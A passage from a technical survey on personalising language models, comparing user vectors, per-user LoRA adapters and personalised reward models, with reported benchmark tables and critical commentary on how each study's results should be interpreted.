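PPlug gives each of a user's past texts a weight based on the product of its vector with the request's vector. If three texts have products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so all three contribute, whereas ordinary retrieval might keep only the first. A small network converts the texts' vectors into the form that the language model uses for words, and PPlug adds up the results using these weights. The sum goes into the input like one extra word, next to a learned instruction vector that is the same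 for every user. The language model stays frozen.

Liu and colleagues report gains of 1.4% to 35.8% over the strongest retrieval method. The largest gain is on film tags, where accuracy on the validation data rose from 0.416 to 0.565. The table below gives results on LaMP's test data. The first three columns are for FlanT5-XXL. The last column repeats the original LaMP paper's scores for the much smaller FlanT5-base, fine-tuned and with retrieved records.

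| Task | No profile | Best retrieval method | PPlug | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.672 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.430 | 0.559 | 0.564 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.242 | 0.266 |
| Headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.537 | 0.516 |

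Given the last column, much of PPlug's largest gain, the 35.8%, may come from learning the task. PPlug's components train on many people's examples of each task, so they can learn how people in general tag films as well as what this user likes. The small model was also trained on such examples, and it did slightly better on film tags with far fewer weights. Running the trained PPlug with another user's vector would help to separate the effect of learning the task from that of learning the user's tastes.

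Other tests suggest that the wider history is useful. When PPlug used only the four most relevant texts, film-tag accuracy fell from 0.565 to 0.492, although most other scores changed little. Adding one retrieved text to the full vector improved results on every task except film tags. As with summaries, a general description and a specific example seem to work well together.

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's behaviour instead of their writing. It trains an encoder to predict a person's next item from the ID numbers, categories and ratings of past ones. The language model then uses the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, which lets each word of the request draw on the user vectors most relevant to it.

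A history of 200 films takes 2,500 tokens as text but 32 in User-LLM. The paper estimates a 78-fold saving in computation by dividing 2,500 by 32, which treats the computation used by the encoder as negligible. User-LLM outperformed a model fine-tuned on the history as text on most tasks, but was worse at predicting the next place a Google reviewer would visit. Its largest gain, 16.33%, was in naming a user's favourite category of place. The paper defines the favourite as the category that appears most often in the history, so a program could find it by counting.

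### Accuracy: text against vectors

User-LLM found that vectors beat text summaries on all three tasks it compared, while LinkedIn found that its best summary beat a vector. In both comparisons, the losing method was a weak version of its kind. User-LLM's summaries were generated by prompting, without training for the task, and LinkedIn's vector entered the model only at the last layer.

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines text summaries and vectors in a system called BLUE. A language model writes several readable profiles of a user, and a frozen embedding model turns each one into a vector. During training, a profile earns more reward if its vector is closer to the next item the user chose than to other items. It also earns a point if the language model can pick that item from a list after reading the profile.

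In the next test, models trained only on Amazon clothing purchases ranked 100 candidates to find the user's next item. The table gives the share of cases in which that item was in the top ten. Random guessing would score 0.10. SASRec is a conventional recommender that turns the purchase history directly into a vector. The middle column gives results for the same embedding model as BLUE, without a written profile.

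| Tested on | SASRec | Last ten items as text | Last ten items and BLUE profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.526 | 0.366 | 0.406 |
| Books | 0.371 | 0.465 | 0.500 |
| Electronics | 0.287 | 0.298 | 0.325 |
| Sports | 0.384 | 0.413 | 0.424 |
| Google reviews | 0.340 | 0.446 | 0.484 |

SASRec was clearly better on clothing, but the text-based systems were better everywhere else. Most of their advantage on books and Google reviews was present without a profile, so it came more from the text embedding model than from the summary. When Tan and colleagues trained the models separately on each type of data, the best vector-based recommender led again on this measure, by 0.579 to 0.524 on average.

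Summaries can also leave out information from the raw history. A language model's predictions of clothing ratings were off by 1.60 stars on average when it had only a BLUE profile, compared with 1.05 when it had the whole history. A profile may record that someone likes practical workwear but not how freely they give five stars. Adding the last ten purchases to the profile cut the error to 1.02.

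AlignXplore+ had a similar weakness. An untrained eight-billion-parameter model picked the film a user preferred 88.6% of the time when given the raw history, but only 75.8% of the time when given the summary. On a test of which style of answer a user preferred, the summary raised accuracy from 42.3% to 86.3%. Stating a preference in words evidently helps a model apply it to an answer, whereas predicting the next film may depend on details that a summary omits.

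### Moving a profile between models

Any language model can read a text summary. AlignXplore+ was trained with one model reading its summaries, but Liu and colleagues also gave them to GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different family. GPT-OSS-20B chose between conversational answers with 69.9% accuracy using these summaries, compared with 52.2% using summaries from the base model without the extra training. On recommendation, it scored 80.4% and 76.6%, respectively.

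Using a summary from one subject to make predictions in another was harder. Summaries of people's preferences in conversations helped to predict which news they would choose, with 74.9% accuracy. Summaries of their news choices predicted which conversational answers they would choose with only 51.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing between two options. These tests combined existing datasets to simulate people who use several services.

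A vector usually works only with the model it was made for. PPlug would need a newly trained connecting network for each language model. According to Arora and colleagues, replacing the encoder that produces the vectors changes what the numbers in them mean, so a company may have to retrain every system that uses them and rebuild its indexes.

Vectors can be much faster, though, and LinkedIn uses them for the jobs and profiles it ranks. A single processor could score 290 of these per second from their full text, with a ranking quality of 0.943 out of 1. Summaries and a smaller ranking model raised the speed to 2,200 per second, with a quality of 0.922, and vectors raised it to 22,000, with a quality of 0.924. For a service with heavy traffic, that is a strong reason to use vectors, even though people can't read them.

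### Reading and correcting a profile

A user can't check a vector by reading it. Even if they knew it reflected an old interest, they couldn't tell which numbers to change. They could delete old records and have the system recompute the vector, but they would have to judge the result from the system's answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that PPlug protects privacy because users could compute their own vectors and upload only those. That would keep the original texts off the company's servers, but vectors can still carry private information. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, to support their claim that encoders condense text well. Combining many texts in one vector may make them harder to recover, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

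A readable profile helps users only if they can see it. In the deployment that Arora and colleagues describe, summaries go into a database for other LinkedIn systems. Corrections would also need to last, because a system that rewrites a summary from the same logs could bring back a mistake the user has removed, unless it treats the correction as part of the profile.

### Useful for prediction but wrong about the person

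A summary that predicts behaviour well may still be false, or describe people in ways they dislike. LinkedIn's summariser sometimes fills gaps with guesses. Given only a teacher's current role and education, it added leadership, public speaking and skill with Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues present this as a benefit for members with sparse profiles, and it may well improve job recommendations, but it could also attribute skills to people who don't have them. In an example based on synthetic data, a summary treated viewing some jobs without applying as a sign of "a cautious approach".

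An LLM judge checked whether LinkedIn's sources supported the claims in the summaries and gave the best-performing version 89.5% for accuracy. LinkedIn also asked 20 employees who volunteered to rate their own summaries from 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 4.0 for capturing the employees' main characteristics and 4.05 for accuracy.

These scores are encouraging, since the participants knew the facts about themselves. But a 5 meant fully accurate, and an average of 4.05 means that at least five of the 20 gave a score below 5. The volunteers worked in engineering, product, data science and management, and people in other jobs or with sparse profiles may get worse summaries. The survey didn't compare the summary with a prompted one or with the member's own description. It also didn't ask whether people objected to any of the guesses or wanted LinkedIn to use the summary.

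One participant rated the summary 4 for accuracy but only 3 for content. For a machine-learning job, this person wanted it to emphasise machine learning and play down general data analysis. Better fact-checking wouldn't resolve this complaint, which was mainly about emphasis. Job seekers may want a profile that reflects the work they hope to do, while a summariser trained on past applications has to describe what they are likely to apply for.

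## Training separate weights for each user

A user vector like PPlug's adds an item to the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. Another method gives each user slightly different weights. Storing a full copy of the model for each user would take too much space, because a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. Researchers instead share one frozen model among all users and train a small adapter for each, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

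### Low-rank adaptation

A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a matrix W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + A × B

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then A is d × r and B is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. When r is 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. If A is (1, 2, 0) and B is (0.1, 0, 0.3), the rows of the correction AB are (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). Each row is a multiple of B, so LoRA can make only fairly simple changes.

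Six numbers replace nine in this example, but the reduction grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, but it also lets the adapter memorise a short history more easily.

Training starts with B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B to make the user's own texts more probable.

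### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which later papers use as a baseline. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. OPPU has two stages:

1. A shared adapter learns the task from other people's examples, such as how to turn a news article into a headline. The researchers merge it into the model and freeze the result.
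2. A private adapter learns from one person's history.

The user's weights are then W₀ + AB + AᵤBᵤ, where AB is the shared correction and AᵤBᵤ the private one. Without the first stage, the model would have to learn from a journalist's few hundred headlines both what headlines are like in general and how this journalist writes them.

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU with Llama-2-7B on six of the original LaMP tasks and a news category task. For each task they chose the 100 users with the longest histories. These users averaged, for example, 960 past reviews in one task and 270 headlines in another. The summary baseline is Richardson and colleagues' method. Every system in the table has had the shared training. The writing scores are ROUGE-1.

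| Task | No profile | Four retrieved records | Summary and one record | Private adapter | Adapter and four records | Adapter, summary and one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.755 | 0.683 | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.587 | 0.600 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
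| Product rating (error) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Headline | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| Paper title | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Tweet | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.577 |

The private adapter beat the non-personalised baseline on every task, but retrieving four records worked better than the adapter on five of the seven. The adapter was more useful when combined with other methods, improving results by about 2.5% on average when added to retrieval and about 7% when added to summaries.

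Some of these differences come from very few answers. The citation task had 123 test questions, so the adapter's accuracy of 0.683, against 0.659, means three more correct answers. On 112 product reviews, the best system was wrong by 16 stars in total and the non-personalised one by 25.

An adapter seems to have an advantage when nothing in the user's history resembles the request. To simulate this, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 records least similar to each request. Retrieving one of these records gave a score of 0.475 on paper titles, no better than using no profile. The private adapter scored 0.493, down from 0.519 with the full history. In one film example, retrieval found no close match, but the adapter had learned that the user often chose the tag "based on a book".

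In film tagging, the adapter reached an accuracy of 0.60 when trained on descriptions together with their tags, but just under 0.50 when trained on either alone. Complete examples matter less in prompts, since Wu and colleagues found that a user's past outputs often worked well without the inputs.

### The cost of a billion adapters

OPPU's adapters have rank 8 and change two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so the number of parameters per user is

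8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304

At two bytes per parameter, an adapter takes up 8.4 MB. Adapters for a billion users would take up about 8.4 petabytes, compared with 14,000 petabytes for full copies of the model. A company with that many users could probably afford to store the adapters.

Training is harder to scale. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) report in *Personalized Pieces* that an OPPU adapter for product ratings takes about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, a billion adapters would take about 38,000 processor-years, although users with short histories would need less time. The service would also have to retrain adapters as users' histories grew and load the right one for each request.

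### Building an adapter from other people's

Per-Pcs, the method in *Personalized Pieces*, trains full adapters for only a few users and assembles everyone else's from pieces of them. It groups users by the content of their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each of 50 groups. It then splits each adapter into pieces, one for each matrix the adapter changes, and trains a small gate for each piece to indicate what kind of text the piece suits.

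For a new user, the system runs the person's history through the model, compares it with the gates and blends the pieces that match best. It needs no further training and stores only which pieces it chose and the weight of each. The approach resembles GroupLens, but it combines parts of other people's adapters instead of their ratings.

Tan and colleagues tested Per-Pcs on 100 randomly chosen users per task. They included a baseline that uses whole adapters from other users, which helps show how much of an adapter's benefit is personal. None of the systems in this table retrieved any records.

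| Task | No profile | Other users' whole adapters | Per-Pcs | User's own adapter (OPPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.536 | 0.480 | 0.592 | 0.560 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.410 | 0.463 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.645 | 0.431 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.485 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.528 | 0.529 |

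Adapters borrowed from other users produced more than three quarters of the gain on headlines, so most of that gain had little to do with the individual. On film tags they didn't help, which suggests that the user's own adapter had learned something specific to that user. The large improvement on product ratings is misleading because adding a random record to the prompt, which the paper counts as non-personalised, had already cut the error from 0.645 to 0.336.

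On tasks that call for a label or rating, Per-Pcs achieved 99.28% of OPPU's performance on average, with 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation. It did clearly worse than OPPU on film tags. Per-Pcs did relatively well for people with fewer than 20 records, who have too little data to train their own adapter.

### Placing users in a shared space

Even a small adapter has far more parameters than most users have training examples. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a person would answer new survey questions from only 20 to 40 earlier answers. An adapter with four million parameters can easily memorise so few answers without learning anything that applies to new questions.

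Aplaud first trains one ordinary adapter on everybody's answers. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts, to rewrite the shared correction AB as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are directions in which the model can change, and Σ holds the strength of each change. Aplaud fixes these directions for everybody and learns a small matrix Cᵤ for each user:

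Wᵤ = W₀ + U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ

Suppose shared training has produced two changes to the model, one that makes answers more trusting of scientists and one that makes them more traditional about family life. Ana's Cᵤ might strengthen the first and weaken the second, while Ben's does the opposite. The changes learned in practice are unlikely to have such clear meanings.

Matrix factorisation follows the same logic. It learns the films' vectors from everybody's ratings, so it needs only a few numbers to describe Ana. Aplaud learns U and V from everybody's answers, so it can describe her correction in a similar way:

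Ana's correction = sum of (Ana's number for a pair of directions × the shared change for that pair)

Li and colleagues point out that their method amounts to factorising the three-way table formed by stacking all users' weight matrices. At cold start, Cᵤ is zero, so a new user gets the shared model, just as a new user in matrix factorisation gets the average ratings.

Aplaud fixes the shared directions before it learns about individuals, whereas matrix factorisation usually learns both together. Aplaud also adds a private rank-1 correction to capture habits that the shared directions can't express. A variant called Aplaud+ compresses Cᵤ further.

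The next table gives accuracy with Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The first column of results shows the best of five adapters whose weights were all shared between users.

| Data | Best shared adapter | GPT-5 with five retrieved answers | OPPU | Aplaud+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Trust in science | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
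| Family and relationships | 0.601 | 0.617 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Economic inequality | 0.471 | 0.521 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| General Social Survey | 0.565 | 0.511 | 0.432 | 0.461 |
| LaMP film tags | 0.705 | not reported | 0.692 | 0.708 |

Aplaud+ beat OPPU on all six datasets, but GPT-5 with retrieval beat Aplaud+ on two of the five surveys. On the General Social Survey, a shared adapter beat every personalised system. Choosing the best of five shared adapters after seeing the results slightly overstates their performance, but a developer would also try several before paying to train separate weights for each user.

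*PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to writing. It puts a small matrix for each user between the shared matrices A and B and adds a private rank-4 correction in each layer. The layers of a user's adapter turned out to learn very similar things, so a smaller version, PLUME-s, shares one private correction across all layers and gives each layer only a rank-1 adjustment. The scores below are ROUGE-1 with Mistral-7B.

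| Method | Parameters per user | Storage at 16 bits | Abstract | Product review | Headline | Paper title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | none | none | 0.349 | 0.388 | 0.219 | 0.465 |
| OPPU, rank 64 | 167.8 million | 336 MB | 0.415 | 0.442 | 0.238 | 0.515 |
| PLUME | 11.4 million | 23 MB | 0.417 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.508 |
| PLUME-s | 3.7 million | 7.4 MB | 0.412 | 0.437 | 0.243 | 0.518 |

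PLUME-s roughly matches OPPU with about 2% of the parameters, and Aplaud+ makes a similar reduction, to about 3.1 million. However, both papers compare their methods with a version of OPPU that has rank 64 and changes seven matrices per layer, which makes it 40 times as large as the original. PLUME-s is only 12% smaller than the original OPPU, which has 4.2 million parameters, and PLUME is almost three times as large.

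PLUME's tests offer a better argument for the shared space. OPPU scored lower in them when its rank was reduced, so it might have done worse on these tasks at its original size. PLUME itself did worse with larger private corrections. It scored best on abstracts at a rank of about 4 and on paper titles at a rank of 1, which is consistent with a bigger adapter overfitting a short history.

PLUME-s reduced training time only slightly, from 4 hours 53 minutes for OPPU to 4 hours 42 minutes. It mainly reduces storage, which was already easier to manage than training time.

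### Retrieval, private weights and both together

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared retrieval with private adapters on all seven LaMP tasks. They used FlanT5-XXL and trained each adapter only on its owner's data, so that one user's information could not reach another. Unlike OPPU, their method had no shared task adapter. For retrieval, they used their earlier system, which chooses among six options for each request, and had it fetch four records.

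The adapters in this table have rank 64. Writing scores are ROUGE-1.

| Task | No profile | Private adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headline | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Paper title | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
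| Email subject | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

Retrieval improved on the non-personalised model by an average of 14.92%, private adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Adding an adapter to retrieval therefore increased the average gain by only about one percentage point. Changing the adapters' rank from 8 to 64 made little difference.

The retrieval system's results depended partly on other people's data, because it learned from many users' examples how to choose among its options. But plain BM25, which needs no training, gave an average gain of roughly 8% across the reported measures.

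The adapters did best on email subjects. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails are private, so FlanT5 had not seen them in training. For some other tasks, the user's history did not match the task well. For example, a researcher's past papers don't include choices between two citations, so the adapter was trained to write abstracts from titles instead.

Salemi and Zamani also examined whether longer histories helped. They scored each user 1 if personalisation improved the result and −1 if it worsened it, and left out users whose result didn't change. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories, and the overall correlation was positive. For retrieval the overall correlation was negative, perhaps because relevant records are harder to find in a large profile.

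Paper titles were an exception for the adapters. In 17 of the 18 cases where performance dropped, the user was not the main author of most papers in their profile. Senior researchers may be listed on many papers that other people wrote, and training on those papers fits the adapter to other people's writing habits.

Salemi and Zamani conclude that retrieval suits users with little data and that adapters work better for users with more. The correlations support this as a tendency, but they don't account for the size of each gain or show how much history a user needs before an adapter starts to outperform retrieval.

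OPPU's stronger results are probably due partly to its shared first stage and partly to its choice of users with longer histories. Its tweet authors averaged 121 past tweets, compared with 16 in Salemi and Zamani's data, and its reviewers had about five times as many reviews.

### Learning from the model's own drafts

All of these adapters learn to predict a person's own text, one token at a time. In *MIRROR*, a Baidu study from October 2026, Lai, Yang and colleagues argue that such training teaches a model to imitate phrasing at the expense of content. They propose a method that trains the model on its own drafts.

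MIRROR runs the same model in two roles. The student receives the request and the user's history and writes a draft. The teacher receives the same input plus the text the user actually wrote. At each position in the draft, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, if the user's real abstract opens with the main result, the teacher may assign higher probability to stating the result early in the draft, without requiring the user's exact words. A variant, MIRROR-F, adds some ordinary imitation of informative words, such as technical terms and names, that also appear in the request or history.

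MIRROR trains one shared model and puts each user's history in the prompt instead of training private weights. With the four-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B, MIRROR-F scored 0.420 in ROUGE-1 on abstracts, compared with 0.395 for the untrained model. OPPU scored 0.370, worse than no personalisation. In PLUME's tests on the same kind of task, OPPU clearly beat the untrained model. The two studies used different models and set-ups, and a baseline's score can depend heavily on how researchers run it.

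Lai and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare the content of each answer with the user's own text. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the content score for abstracts from 0.695 to 0.600, while MIRROR-F raised it to 0.714. This supports their complaint about imitation. On headlines, however, MIRROR-F scored 0.098, below the untrained model's 0.114, so it didn't always preserve content. MIRROR and MIRROR-F also lost less performance than ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of writing absent from their training.

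The study moves away from training by copying, but its main tests still score answers higher when they resemble what the user wrote. The teacher also depends on that text. No users judged whether the answers were more useful to them.

### When separate weights are worth their cost

For most users, retrieval is the better first choice. It works with a short history, and the service can add or remove a record without retraining.

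A developer should then try a shared task adapter, because a single adapter serves all users, however many there are. In PLUME's tests, a shared adapter raised the score on paper titles from 0.391 to 0.465, and private OPPU adapters raised it to 0.515. Without the shared adapter for comparison, the full gain of 0.124 might have seemed to come from personalisation.

Private weights make most sense for people who have hundreds of examples of one repeated task and whose habits are clearer from their whole history than from any single record. Film tagging is the clearest case in these studies. An adapter might also suit somebody who wants to keep their history on their own computer and can train the adapter there. Replacing retrieved records with an adapter can shorten prompts, but the best results usually came from using both, which keeps the retrieved records in the prompt.

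A large service could limit private adapters to its heaviest users. For the most active 1% of a billion people, OPPU's original adapters would take up 84 terabytes. Training them at 20 minutes each would still take about 380 processor-years, so the service should first check that the adapters work better than retrieval for those users.

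## Learning from a user's choices between answers

An adapter trained on somebody's emails can learn how that person writes, but not which answers they like to read. To learn that, a system can show the person two answers to the same request and record which one they pick. Each choice takes a few seconds, but the system doesn't learn the reason for it. Someone who picks the shorter of two recipes may want shorter answers, or may just dislike the mushrooms in the longer one. The thumbs-up button in many products reveals even less, because the user rates one answer without comparing it to another.

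### Turning choices into scores

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a request x. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Bayesian personalised ranking applies the same formula, with the same function σ, to items in a catalogue. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training reduces the following loss, added up over all the recorded choices:

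loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

Standard training fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices. Suppose 60 out of 100 people like short answers, 40 like detailed ones, and everyone picks their favourite kind nine times out of ten. Short answers then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the comparisons. The best single model gives short answers a lead of 0.32, because σ(0.32) is 0.58. The true lead is 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second, so the model has learned a mild preference that nobody holds. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will give everyone short answers, including the 40 people who usually reject them. More data of the same sort would only make the estimate of 58% more precise.

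*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the model ends up treating detailed and concise answers as equally good.

### Personal weights on shared features

A developer could train a separate reward model for each user, but that typically takes thousands of choices per person, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method, PReF, assumes instead that people care about the same few features of an answer and differ in how much weight they give to each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling. In both methods, user u's reward is a product of two short vectors:

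r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ is a list of feature scores for the answer, computed by a single network shared by all users, and w_u is the user's own list of weights.

This is matrix factorisation, except that LoRe and PReF compute each item's vector from its text, much as a recommender can use a new film's description. Plain matrix factorisation learns a film's vector from its ratings. Here an "item" is a request together with an answer, and a language model writes a new answer almost every time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Nearly every item therefore has no ratings, and plain matrix factorisation would have no vector for it. In LoRe's experiments, an existing reward model turned each request and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a single learned matrix reduced these to a few feature scores.

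LoRe requires a user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, while PReF allows any weights but penalises large ones. If a LoRe feature rewards brevity, a user's weight on it can't be negative, so the network needs a separate feature for people who like detail.

### Three choices by a new user

Suppose that training has produced two features, brevity and warmth, each scored from 0 to 3. A new user makes three choices:

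| Choice | Chosen answer (brevity, warmth) | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The feature network stays fixed, so the system only has to find two weights. As in PReF, it looks for the w that makes this total as large as possible, where d is the difference for each choice:

Σ log σ(w · d) − (β ÷ 2) × |w|²

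The penalty β matters when there is so little data. All three choices fit a user who likes both brevity and warmth, so without a penalty the model's weights could grow without limit, making its predictions more and more certain.

With β at 0.5, the first two choices give a weight of 0.96 for brevity and −0.41 for warmth. The user seems to dislike warmth only because the shorter answer in the first pair was also the colder one. In the third pair, both answers are equally brief and the user picks the warmer one, which changes the weights to 1.10 for brevity and 0.26 for warmth.

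The system now has two drafts for a new request, a terse one (3, 0) and a short, friendly one (2, 2). They score about 3.3 and 2.7, so it sends the terse draft, but it estimates only a 64% chance that this user prefers that draft. After two choices, its estimate would have been 85%.

The third question was useful because it separated two explanations that the first had not. PReF chooses questions on this principle, by looking for the pair of answers whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the user's choices so far. In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

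A user's weights are still very uncertain after three choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises LoRe and PReF for making a single estimate of each user's weights, with no measure of uncertainty, and for not using what is known about other users' weights to make it.

Learned features have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label PReF's features by looking at the answers with the highest and lowest scores. It suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". This is encouraging, but the training data came from simulated users whom the researchers had given exactly these kinds of tastes.

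### Simulated choosers and real ones

PersonalLLM and PRISM are two of the main datasets for this work. PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts, each with answers from eight language models, and ten existing reward models scored every answer. It has no human users, so Bose and colleagues simulated each one by averaging the ten scores with random weights that add up to 1. They created 1,000 users for training and 1,000 new ones, who each made nine choices. The table shows how often each method predicted the new users' other choices.

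| How much the simulated users differ | One reward model for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Very different | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Moderately different | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Nearly alike | 93.1% | 96.1% |

LoRe clearly outperforms the other methods, but the test matches its assumptions. Each simulated user scores answers by LoRe's own formula, a weighted average of a few shared scores. The comparisons are also easy, since each pairs the user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The result shows that LoRe can recover this structure when it exists, but not that real people's preferences have it.

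For PRISM, about 1,500 real participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and gave feedback on the answers. Bose and colleagues split 1,286 of these participants into equal training and test groups. With fewer than four choices from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their remaining choices, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model shared by all users.

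There are good reasons to doubt this result. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that LoRe's published code does not reproduce it, because of a problem in how the data was prepared.

PReF's results on PRISM come from simulated users. The method learns best when many people judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants and make 50 choices for each prompt. After ten of these choices, an LLM judge preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for answers written using the participants' own instructions to the model.

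Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who each compared answers to 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate a volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

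This is the best evidence for PReF, because real people judged answers written for them. But nobody in the study saw answers adapted to another volunteer's weights. If most people like a clearer layout, for example, answers adapted to anybody's weights might have won many of the same comparisons.

### A vector that the model can ignore

LoRe and PReF calculate a user's weights by solving a small fitting problem. Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, trains a network to do the job. This network, the encoder, reads a handful of the user's choices and produces a user vector z. More exactly, it produces an average and a spread for each number in z, so the system has some idea of how uncertain it is. The reward model then scores an answer using both the text and z. Training maximises

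average of log P(choices | z) − β × KL(distribution of z for this user ‖ standard distribution)

The KL term measures how far the user's distribution has moved from a standard one shared by all users. It discourages the encoder from memorising a few choices, but it can also lead the encoder to stop distinguishing between users. A reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, because some answers are simply better. If the vector z helps only a little at first, training can reduce the total penalty by giving every user the standard distribution. The reward model then ignores z and scores answers the same way for everyone.

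Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this often happens. To diagnose it, they gave each user an imaginary opposite, with every choice reversed. The user and the opposite had vectors of about the same size with opposite signs in a working system, but the same vector in a collapsed one.

The remedy is to train the encoder to keep them apart. Kim and Kim add a penalty whose main part is

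½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap))

where μ is the average vector for the user and μ_swap the one for the opposite. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If a user's vector is (0.8, −0.3) and the opposite's is (−0.8, 0.3), the penalty is 0. If both have (0.8, −0.3), it is 1. A second part of the penalty keeps the spread the same for both, since reversing somebody's choices shouldn't make them any more or less certain. The full method also allows more complicated distributions than VPL does, and relies on the vector more when it carries a clear signal.

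The next table gives accuracy on simulated users with an eight-billion-weight Llama model.

| Simulated users | One reward model for all | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who disagree about dogs and cats | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, who also include instruction-following and truthfulness | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

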